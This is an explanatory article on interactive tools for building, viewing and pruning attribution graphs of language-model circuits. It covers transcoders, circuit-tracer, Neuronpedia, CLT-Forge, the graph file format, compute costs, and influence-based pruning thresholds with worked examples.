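# Interactive Tools for Exploring Large Neural Network Circuit Graphs

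## What a circuit graph is and why it needs an interface

A circuit graph is a diagram of the steps a neural network takes to turn an input into an output. Its nodes stand for pieces of the network's internal activity, and its edges stand for the effects of one piece on another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe neural networks' internal computations in human terms, draw these graphs to find out how a language model produced a particular word. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced a kind of circuit graph called the attribution graph, and several other groups have since rebuilt the method. The Anthropic team published it with an interactive viewer because even a short text can produce a graph with millions of edges.

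### From tokens to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP works within a single position and consists of many simple units called neurons. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and all the outputs added so far. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) follows earlier work in calling this sum the residual stream. The model uses the final vector to compute a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

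Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor nodes for a graph of this process. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore train a second, much wider network, called a dictionary, to re-express the model's activity in terms of features. A feature is a direction in that activity that ideally represents one recognisable concept. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the tokens feeding most strongly into one early feature in GPT-2 small were word endings such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so the feature apparently responds to Polish surnames.

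The commonest dictionary, the sparse autoencoder, takes in the activity at one point in the model and reconstructs that same activity. This shows which concepts are present there and leaves open how the model computed them. To connect a feature before an MLP with a feature after it, one would still have to go through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP itself: it takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues it computes

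z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it fires on a given input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises the squared error against the real MLP's output plus a penalty on the activations, and the penalty keeps most features silent at any moment.

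Switching from autoencoders to transcoders doesn't seem to make features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder, both trained on the same layer of the model Pythia-410M, and judged each feature without knowing its origin. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, though samples of 50 are too small to rank the two methods.

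Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of all later MLPs. Models often repeat a signal layer after layer, which keeps it strong. One prompt was an analogy from Zagreb and Croatia to Copenhagen and its country. On this prompt, ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder combined these into features of the first layer.

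### Building the graph for one prompt

The graph describes a replacement model, made by swapping all of the original model's MLPs for transcoders, rather than the original itself. On its own, the replacement model only roughly reproduces the original's behaviour. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer research model, with ten million features, chose the same next token as the original on about half of their test prompts, which excluded easy prompts where the original was more than 80% confident. To correct the replacement model for the prompt under study, they add back, at every layer and position, whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, and they hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model. The corrected model then matches the original's output exactly, but because the corrections guarantee this match, it is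 not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

An attribution graph is a directed graph of this corrected copy, for one prompt and one output. It has four types of node:

- Input nodes are the tokens of the prompt.
- Feature nodes are active features, each at a particular token position, so that a feature which fires on two tokens appears twice.
- Error nodes hold the corrections. They have outgoing edges and no incoming ones, and nobody can say what they mean.
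- Logit nodes are the candidate next tokens. The open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present in *circuit-tracer* includes the ten likeliest, or fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability.

An edge from a source node s to a target node t carries the number

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the connection's weight, which is how much the target's input changes for each unit of source activation. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5. The edge is then 2, so the "Texas" feature adds 2 to the "say Austin" feature's input. A negative edge reduces the target's input. The edges into a feature, plus any constant term, add up to its total input before the activation function, so the graph fully explains why the feature fired, at least within the replacement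 model.

For two features at the same token position, the basic term of the weight w(s→t) is the dot product of the source's decoder vector, which specifies what the source writes, and the target's encoder vector, which determines what the target responds to. A cross-layer feature has several decoder vectors, so the term uses the sum of those that write to layers before the target. Information moves between positions through attention, and w(s→t) adds up the contributions of all routes through attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. These contributions are linear only because the attention patterns are frozen, so an edge shows what attention carried but not why the model attended there.

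The software fills in the graph by working backwards from the output. It computes all the edges into one target node with a single backward pass through the model, holding every nonlinear part constant, and repeats this for each active feature.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a circuit graph. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, features for the word "capital" feed others that promote naming a capital, and both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". Another path runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. The graph describes the copy, so these paths are only a hypothesis about the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original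 and activated California features in their place, it answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the original also uses the intermediate Texas step.

Researchers have not settled on a list of node types. *ADAG* (2026) builds its graphs from MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, an option that Ameisen and colleagues had also left open. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graph. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the website Neuronpedia could draw graphs of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features. These graphs show attention features as triangles and transcoder features as circles.

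### One prompt or a whole task

Earlier papers often use "circuit" differently, to mean the set of attention heads and layers that a model uses for an entire task. The standard example, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* cites, is the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for identifying indirect objects. Given a sentence that says Mary and John went to a shop and stops just before naming the person John handed a drink to, the model should continue with "Mary". To find such a circuit, researchers collect similar sentences, choose a measure of success, write contrasting versions of each sentence, and swap activity between the versions one component at a time to see which components matter. The resulting circuit holds for the task on average, and its nodes are components of the model.

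An attribution graph is built from a single prompt and holds only for that prompt. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, because it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general. This limit can matter even within a narrow task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco (2026) traced the indirect-object task prompt by prompt with a method based on attention heads. The circuits formed distinct clusters based on sentence structure, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters. A single circuit for the whole task would average these mechanisms.

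Ameisen and colleagues tried to get the general circuit from the transcoders, since the dot product of decoder and encoder vectors is the same for every prompt, but they ran into interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some nonzero weight, including pairs that never fire together and so never affect each other. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections led to features with no visible relation to games. Restricting the graph to features active on one prompt removes most of this clutter, which is a practical reason for working prompt by prompt. Ameisen and colleagues did recover a readable general circuit on the narrow domain of two-digit addition.

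### Earlier viewers

Interactive viewers for the insides of neural networks predate attribution graphs. OpenAI's *Microscope* held pictures of every significant neuron in eight vision models, each with its own link, and cut the time needed to inspect a neuron from minutes to seconds (InfoQ, April 2020). The nodes of its graphs were whole layers, whereas a viewer in *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* showed individual neurons. Clicking a neuron brought up the 50 neurons most strongly connected to it in the previous layer and the 50 in the next. For language models, OpenAI released Transformer Debugger in March 2024. It let users switch off individual neurons and watch the effect without writing code (InfoQ, 2024), and it handled autoencoder features as well as neurons and attention heads. In the same year, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) presented the *LM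 Transparency Tool*, which draws the flow of information behind a single prediction. Its nodes are the token vectors after each block, its edges are attention and MLP operations, and a threshold makes the graph denser or sparser.

In most of these graphs, a node is a location in the model, and the reader still has to find out what happened there. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that circuits made of heads and neurons have limited use because those units have many meanings. When the nodes are features, each has a candidate meaning, and a path through the graph can read like a chain of reasoning. But features can be far more numerous than heads or neurons. Tufanov and colleagues describe a large model as having thousands of attention heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas the transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku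 has 30 million features.

### The size of the graph and the work of the interface

Only a tiny fraction of those features fire on any one prompt, roughly a hundred per token position according to Ameisen and colleagues. At that rate, a 20-token prompt has about 2,000 feature nodes. A feature can influence any feature in a later layer at the same or a later position, which is about a quarter of all ordered pairs, so about a million edges are possible. The largest Haiku transcoder averaged 235 active features per token, which by the same calculation allows more than five million edges. Ameisen and colleagues also report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges.

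Circuit graphs grow quickly with prompt length, because the number of active features is proportional to that length and the table of edges grows with the square of the number of features. This makes them harder to compute as well as to read. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traces a two-billion-parameter model as it writes programs, keeps at most 8,192 feature nodes per graph to save memory and skips prompts longer than 550 characters.

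Most of the edges are weak, and software can prune the graph down to the nodes and edges that matter most for the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. If it has 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, the average node has about 67 incoming edges. Each edge explains only part of why a feature fired, and the reader then has to work out why the node at the other end was active.

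The first of three jobs for an interface to such a graph is to show less of it, by letting the user choose how much appears and by emphasizing the selected node's strongest connections. Tools that don't show features also need to limit what they display. The example flow diagram in *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) covers only the last five of the model's 32 layers because showing them all would make it too tall.

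The interface also has to show what each node represents on demand. A feature is initially labeled only by its layer, position and index number, so to learn what it represents, the user must look at texts on which it fires and the tokens it promotes. Showing all this for hundreds of features at once would obscure the graph, so the viewer from Ameisen and colleagues shows it when the user points at or clicks a node.

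The third job is to keep track of what the user has explored. Following a path means choosing at every node and sometimes going back to try another branch, and nobody can hold dozens of half-understood features in mind while doing so. The viewer therefore lets the user collect chosen nodes in a smaller graph, name them, and merge those with the same role into one unit, called a supernode. The tool still takes practice. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface is fairly complex, and they provide a simplified diagram for every key result so that readers can follow the paper without using it.

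## Choosing a tool and producing a graph

Ameisen and colleagues released the code for their viewer in March 2025, but it only displays finished graphs. Anyone who wanted to trace an open model first had to write software to compute the graph. Hanna and colleagues note that no public implementation of the method existed when they started on theirs. Several tools can now compute these graphs, and they differ in which models they cover, how much programming they require, and what the nodes in their graphs represent.

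### Tools for attribution graphs

Anthropic's viewer on its own suits people who already have a graph file. Anyone can open the published graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Neuronpedia, according to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), but outsiders can't trace that model on a new prompt because Anthropic keeps its weights private. The feature panel in the public tools shows example texts, promoted and suppressed tokens, and some summary statistics. To study addition, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic drew three extra plots for each feature active on the equals sign, showing how it responds across all two-digit sums. A researcher who wants plots for another narrow domain will probably have to make them.

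The circuit-tracer library adds the missing computation. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as fellows at the company, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built a hosted version. Both came out in May 2025. The library runs on the user's own machine, from Python or the command line, and opens its graphs in Anthropic's viewer, which has four panes. One shows the whole graph, and another lists the nodes that most affect the selected node and those it most affects. A third describes the selected feature, and the last shows a smaller graph of the nodes the user has pinned.

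Of the tools for attribution graphs, circuit-tracer gives the most control. The user can supply new transcoders, trace something other than a single token's logit, and change features while the model generates a whole passage. The viewer stores pinned nodes and supernodes in the page's URL, so a script can read the groups and use them in an experiment. But the local version needs a GPU and some Python, and it doesn't include the feature labels that a language model wrote for Neuronpedia.

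Neuronpedia needs only a browser. In June 2025 it could trace only one model, Gemma-2 2B. Lin reported that a graph took a few seconds and that users had made almost 5,000. The site has since added Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-1.7B. Support for Qwen3-1.7B includes attention features, for which Lin and colleagues added a list of the feature pairs that led the model to attend from one position to another. Ordinary attribution graphs don't explain why the model attends where it does. Users can steer features from the graph, save a subgraph and share it by copying the link.

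In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* introduced a "Remix" button, which opens an existing graph's prompt for editing and generates a new graph from the result. For Gemma-2 2B, it can also switch between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, which gives users an easy way to check a finding. Some differences are expected because cross-layer transcoders shorten paths that merely repeat a signal, but an intermediate concept that appears with only one type of transcoder is somewhat suspect.

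CLT-Forge may be the better starting point if nobody has trained transcoders for the model of interest. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) combines code for training cross-layer transcoders with automatic labelling and a viewer, and uses circuit-tracer to compute and prune the graphs. Its developers wrote the viewer in Dash, a Python framework for web pages, because they wanted something simpler than Neuronpedia that academic groups could extend. Users can group features into clusters, draw edges between the clusters and change a whole cluster's activity, and a background job computes the effects. Draye and colleagues have so far demonstrated the library on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

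| | circuit-tracer with Anthropic's viewer | Neuronpedia | CLT-Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph type | Per-layer or cross-layer transcoder features | The same; also attention features for Qwen3-1.7B | Cross-layer transcoder features |
| Models | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen3 up to 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 up to 27B; others if the user supplies transcoders | Gemma-2 2B, Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, Gemma 3; uploaded graphs of other models | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B demonstrated |
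| Pruning control | Node and edge thresholds before export; further filtering in the viewer | Thresholds at generation; further filtering in the viewer | circuit-tracer's pruning |
| Feature dashboards | Example texts and tokens; the user writes the labels | Example texts and tokens with automatic labels | Example texts and tokens with automatic labels |
| Grouping | Supernodes | Supernodes | Clusters, with edges drawn by the user |
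| Steering | From code | From the graph, for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen3-4B among others | From the viewer, for features or clusters |
| Sharing | Graph files; web address stores the subgraph | Links, saved subgraphs, downloads with labels | Local viewer |

### Tools for graphs of model components

Two tools from 2026 build graphs without transcoders, using parts of the model itself as nodes. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, which finds circuits for a whole task. Its nodes are attention heads, MLPs or single neurons. It can search for circuits in any model that the TransformerLens library can load, which includes more than two hundred architectures. It offers thirteen search methods, six of them tested across the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

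Most of these methods need every example as a pair, a clean prompt and a corrupted one that calls for a different answer. The basic method, edge attribution patching, scores the edge from component u to component v as

s(u→v) = (x_u − x_u′) · ∂L/∂x_v

where x_u and x_u′ are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and L measures success at the task. An edge in an attribution graph gives what a feature contributes compared with being silent, whereas this score estimates how much the outcome depends on the difference between two prompts. Anything the prompts share drops out. The choice of pairs therefore decides what the circuit can show, and writing good pairs has been a practical obstacle. CircuitKIT can build the corrupted half from a user's own table of questions and answers, and two of its stable methods need no corrupted half at all. It saves its results as a file of scores,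 which other modules read to test the circuit or to prune and edit the model. This suits an engineer who wants to know which parts of a model matter for a task, more than a researcher who wants to know what the model represented on one prompt.

The other tool, ACC++, is the method behind Franco's prompt-by-prompt study of indirect objects. Its nodes are also model components, but each edge is a signal, the part of one component's output that makes a later attention head attend to a particular token. The software starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head in the trace, it ranks the candidate signals and removes them, strongest first, until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges, and the search continues from the components that produced them. The method needs only one forward pass, without a second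 prompt or any training.

The graphs are small, averaging 87 nodes and 215 edges on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 688 nodes and 7,086 edges for the method's predecessor. A language model then writes a short description of each signal, which a dashboard displays. In Franco's test, the description fit the signal better than chance for only 31% of signals in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small. A graph of 215 edges is easier to read than one of 20,000, but most edges in the Gemma-2 2B graphs lack a reliable description. The method also explains attention but reveals little about what happens inside an MLP. Anthropic's *headvis* is a separate viewer for inspecting individual attention heads.

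### From prompt to displayed graph

The steps are much the same in every tool for attribution graphs. One example prompt is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which Hanna and colleagues trace in Gemma-2 2B.

The user first picks a model and a matching set of transcoders. In circuit-tracer, the user specifies both by their names on Hugging Face, the website where most open models are published. Gemma-2 2B has a per-layer set and two cross-layer sets, one with 426,000 features and one with 2.5 million. Cross-layer transcoders give sparser graphs but are harder to train, so most other models have only per-layer ones. Sets with more features allow a richer analysis but can require a very large amount of computation. For this reason, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which accompanied a large set of transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, advises people doing circuit work to consider 16,000 features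 per layer instead of 262,000.

To use new transcoders, a user needs one for every MLP and a configuration file that specifies where in the model each one reads and writes. The texts on which each feature fires most strongly must go in the same repository, or the viewer will have nothing to show when someone clicks a node. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that version 0.3.1 of circuit-tracer now works with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, as long as the user writes a short mapping from the model's part names to the ones circuit-tracer expects.

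The user next chooses a target. A graph explains the prediction of one next token, so the prompt has to stop just before the word of interest. If the answer spans several tokens, the user must trace each one separately, with the earlier ones added to the prompt. By default, circuit-tracer targets the most likely next tokens, but it also accepts any function of the logits, such as the difference between two of them.

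This choice changes the graph. In the 18-layer research model of Ameisen and colleagues, the Michael Jordan prompt produced two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other runs from the name and raises basketball while lowering football. If the target is the difference between the two logits, the edge from a source s becomes

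A(s→basketball) − A(s→football)

When the target is the difference between the two logits, a feature that adds 2 to both has an edge weight of 0, so most of the general "sport" path should disappear. A feature that adds 2 to basketball and takes 1 from football has an edge weight of 3. The ordinary target helps explain why the model output "basketball" at all, while the difference helps explain why it ranked basketball above football. Anyone reading someone else's graph needs to know which target it uses.

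The software then computes the edges, by default for 256 target nodes at a time, and produces a large table of direct effects. Saving this table before pruning is worthwhile because the user can then prune again at another threshold without repeating the tracing, which takes far more work than pruning. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output and the edges that account for 98% of what remains.

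Finally, circuit-tracer writes the pruned graph to a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and starts a small server to show the graph in a browser. One command can run every step from tracing to display. On Neuronpedia, the user clicks "New Graph", chooses a model and types the prompt, and the site produces and displays the graph. The thresholds are under "Advanced".

### The graph file

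The file format is the reason that graphs can move between tools. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* sets out the version that its site accepts, which follows Anthropic's original format. A file has four parts:

- `metadata` holds the prompt, its tokens, the name of the model and, optionally, the settings used to trace and prune the graph.
- `qParams` stores the state of the screen: the pinned nodes, the supernodes and the node last clicked.
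- `nodes` lists each node with its type, layer, token position and label. It can also give the node's activation and influence.
- `links` lists the edges, each with a source, a target and a weight.

A node's identifier combines its layer, feature number and position, so `0_253_1` is feature 253 of layer 0 at position 1. The texts and tokens for the feature panel sit elsewhere, and the file only points to them. If they are on Neuronpedia, the file has to merge the layer l and the feature's index i into a single number:

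n = (l + i)(l + i + 1)/2 + i

Feature 5 of layer 2 becomes 7 · 8/2 + 5 = 33. No other pair of layer and index gives 33, so two features with the same index in different layers can't be confused. Without this step, a graph file may link a node to the wrong dashboard, and a reader would then interpret the node using another feature's texts. The site's validator reports missing fields but doesn't catch this kind of wrong number.

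The format also limits what a viewer can do. The pruning slider uses the nodes' influence values, which are optional, so it can't prune a graph whose file lacks them. The slider can also only hide nodes that are in the file. To recover a feature that fell below the threshold before export, the user has to return to the saved table. The record of the pruning settings is optional too, so a graph from someone else may look complete without any indication of how much they pruned.

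Tools that use Neuronpedia's graph format don't have to share any code. Researchers at the company Goodfire uploaded a graph of GPT-2 small to Neuronpedia, and the research group EleutherAI uploaded one of a four-layer model. Other programs can also read Neuronpedia-compatible graphs. Lin and colleagues describe a community program, circuit-motifs, that counts recurring patterns of connections in them, a technique from systems biology.

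### Memory, time and prompt length

By November 2025, Hanna and colleagues had tested circuit-tracer on models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work on feature circuits had stopped at 2 billion. In the 2026 documentation for version 0.5.0, they also list transcoders for GPT-OSS 20B and for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters (the package for this version comes from a fork, a separate copy of the official code). The library can load the listed transcoders, but the list doesn't show how fast they run. The Gemma 3 models need a second, experimental way of running the model, which is slower and uses more memory.

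Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma-2 2B, which Google's free Colab notebooks provide, and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. These figures are modest given the size of the transcoders. Draye and colleagues' transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Each feature has one decoder vector for every layer it can write to, from 16 vectors in the first layer down to one in the last. That makes 136 sets of 65,536 vectors with 2,048 numbers each, or about 18 billion numbers, to explain a model with roughly one billion parameters. circuit-tracer keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, so it uses about as much GPU memory as the model alone.

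Prompt length is harder to get around, since it increases both the computing time and the size of the table of effects. When Neuronpedia added Qwen3-4B in August 2025, it limited that model's prompts to 64 tokens. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, said that the limit would rise after some work on memory use, but the site's updates of November 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 give no new figure. Longer prompts also crowd the nodes too closely to click, so for prompts of more than 16 tokens the viewer has an "Expand" switch that widens the graph and lets the user scroll.

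The usual remedy on the user's own machine is to compute only part of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes work backward from the output, processing the feature with the most influence so far at each step, so that they can stop early and still have the most important part. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer limits the graph for the same purpose, by default to 7,500 feature nodes. With roughly a hundred active features per token, a prompt reaches this limit at about 75 tokens. In longer prompts, some active features are left out of the graph even before any pruning.

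Images make the problem much worse. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong et al., 2026) traces how Gemma-3-4B answers questions about pictures. The model turns every picture into 256 tokens, and the paper's transcoders allow up to 48 active features per token in each of 34 layers, so the picture alone can activate almost 418,000 features. A complete table of their effects on one another, at four bytes per number, would fill about 700 gigabytes. Capping the graph at 7,500 features would reduce the table to 225 megabytes but keep fewer than 2% of the picture's features. That may well be enough if a few features have most of the influence, but the graph alone can't show whether they do.

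If a model has no transcoders, training them takes far more compute than producing a graph. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for Gemma-2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with five million features and three times as much training text, they estimate 3,844 hours. Draye and colleagues needed 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours, for Llama-3.2-1B. They also had to store the model's activity on 300 million tokens of text, which would have filled about 20 terabytes uncompressed and took up around 4 after compression. Few academic groups can do this for many models, so most people trace models for which somebody else has already trained transcoders.

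## Setting the pruning thresholds

The node threshold (0.8 by default) and the edge threshold (0.98 by default) determine how much of the table of direct effects is displayed. Both are easy to misread. For example, a node threshold of 0.8 doesn't keep 80% of the nodes or 80% of the explanation.

### From edge weights to influence

The simplest rule drops every edge whose weight falls below a fixed threshold, and Yang and colleagues prune their graphs of a vision-language model this way. But an edge's weight measures only how much the source affects the target, so this rule can keep a strong edge into an irrelevant feature and drop a weaker edge on the main route to the output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore score each node by its influence, its estimated effect on the output through all direct and indirect paths. The circuit-tracer library uses the same algorithm.

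The software first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value. It then divides each weight by the total weight entering the same node, so that each node's incoming weights sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry A(t, s) is the share of node t's input that comes directly from node s. A feature that receives 3 from one source, 1 from another and −1 from a third gets shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

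The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix A² contains the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Endless sums of matrices can grow without limit, but this one stops, because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and every path is therefore finite. The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* confirms this on a toy network with 8 layers and 306 active nodes, where every power of A from the eighth on is zero. The formula with the inverse is thus exact.

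A node's influence is its entry in the row of B that belongs to the output token. If the graph has several output tokens, the software averages their rows, weighting each token l by its probability p(l):

influence(s) = Σ p(l) · B(l, s) / Σ p(l)

The published pseudocode multiplies B by these weights from the wrong side, so copying it literally gives every node an influence of zero. The paper's text describes the calculation correctly.

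On a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Hanna and colleagues found that Gemma-2 2B gave "Austin" a probability of 44%, "not" 8%, "the" 5%, "Texas" 4% and "Fort" 4%. In a graph that traces all five tokens, the averaging gives "Austin" only about two-thirds of the weight, so some nodes may appear mainly because they promote "not" or "the". A user who cares only about "Austin" can trace that token alone.

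Taking absolute values can also give a feature a large influence score when its net effect is zero. This can happen when the feature raises the output along one path and lowers it by the same amount along another, because influence adds the strengths of both paths regardless of sign. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead, but that removes inhibition from the calculation.

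With the influences in hand, the software ranks the nodes from most to least influential and adds up their influences down the list. It keeps nodes until the running total reaches the threshold, as a share of the sum over all nodes. It then recalculates A and the influences for the smaller graph and gives each remaining edge a score:

score(s→t) = A(t, s) · influence(t)

An edge scores highly if it supplies much of the input to an influential node. Output tokens have no outgoing edges, so the software uses their probabilities in place of their influence. It ranks the edges by score and keeps the top ones until their scores add up to 98% of the total.

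### A worked example

A small example graph has one input token E, three features F1, F2 and F3, and one output L. L receives 0.6 of its input from F1, 0.3 from F2 and 0.1 from F3. F1 and F3 receive all their input from E, while F2 receives half from F1 and half from E.

F2 and F3 affect L only directly, so their influences are 0.3 and 0.1. F1 has a direct path of strength 0.6 and a path through F2 of strength 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, for a total of 0.75. Every path starts at E, whose influence is 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. The four influences sum to 2.15.

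| Node | Direct share of L's input | Influence | Cumulative share of 2.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| F1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| F2 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| F3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the smallest sufficient set is E and F1. The user sees a chain from E to F1 to L but not F2, even though F2 supplies 30% of L's direct input. The chain accounts for 81% of the total influence but only 60% of what reaches L. These figures differ because a path adds to the total once for every node it passes through, so nodes near the start of many paths, such as E, account for much of it. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds correspond only very roughly to the share of influence that remains after pruning.

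The exact wording of the cut-off also matters in a graph this small. In the pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues, a node stays if the cumulative share up to and including it is at most the threshold. F1's share is 0.81, so this rule would drop F1 too, leaving E and L unconnected. The same pseudocode does keep the edge that crosses the threshold. Hanna and colleagues write in the library's documentation that it keeps nodes with cumulative influence of at least the threshold. Read literally, that would keep the least important nodes and discard E, so they presumably mean the smallest set that reaches the threshold. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, including or excluding the one node that crosses the threshold seldom matters unless someone is trying to reproduce a published graph exactly.

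Raising the node threshold to 0.95 brings F2 back, and the edge threshold then determines which edges remain. Without F3, L receives two-thirds of its input from F1 and one-third from F2. The edge scores are 0.83 for E→F1, 0.67 for F1→L, 0.33 for F2→L, and 0.17 for each of the two edges into F2. An edge threshold of 0.98 keeps all five. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only the top three, so F2 still has an edge to the output but no incoming edges to explain why it fired. This is a good reason to set the edge threshold much higher than the node threshold.

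### Completeness and replacement scores

The thresholds control how much the software removes, and two scores measure how much the remaining graph explains. The completeness score is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, weighting each receiving node by its influence. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from input tokens to the output through features alone. Every path in the full graph starts at a token or an error node, so the replacement score equals the combined influence of the tokens.

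Both scores were designed for unpruned graphs, where they measure how much the transcoders fail to explain. To apply them to a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors too. In the example at a node threshold of 0.8, F2 and F3 become errors. L then gets 60% of its input from a visible source, and F1, whose influence is now 0.6, gets all of its input from one. Completeness is

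(1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75

and the replacement score is 0.6. Completeness gives partial credit for every explained input, whereas a single error at the start of a path disqualifies the whole path from the replacement score.

Longer paths therefore widen the gap between the scores. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer research model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer ones, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If errors supply about a fifth of the input at every step, paths of these lengths should give error-free shares near 0.8^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. A user who looks only at completeness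 would think the two graphs almost equally good, though most of the influence in the per-layer graph comes from error nodes.

Several things make the scores hard to compare:

- Prompt length affects them. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measured both scores on unpruned graphs of 300 conversations with two, four or six turns, and both rose with length. The paper offers possible reasons but doesn't test them, so a higher score on a longer prompt doesn't show that the features explain it better.
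- Removed nodes can cancel out. In their five-organisation review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe adding each removed node's effects to the error node at the same layer and position, before taking absolute values. If one removed feature contributes 2 to a target and another contributes −2, the error node shows no change, and the score misses the loss of both.
- The same names can refer to a smaller graph. As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines Neuronpedia's versions, only features that the user has grouped count as explained. A score for twenty pinned nodes and a score for the whole graph are answers to different questions.

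Ameisen and colleagues don't score the simplified diagrams in their paper, because those leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that detect a maths problem in the prompt. A diagram with a low score can still be useful, as long as its readers know that it shows only a selection of the features.

### How size trades against completeness

Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four node thresholds. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

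| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

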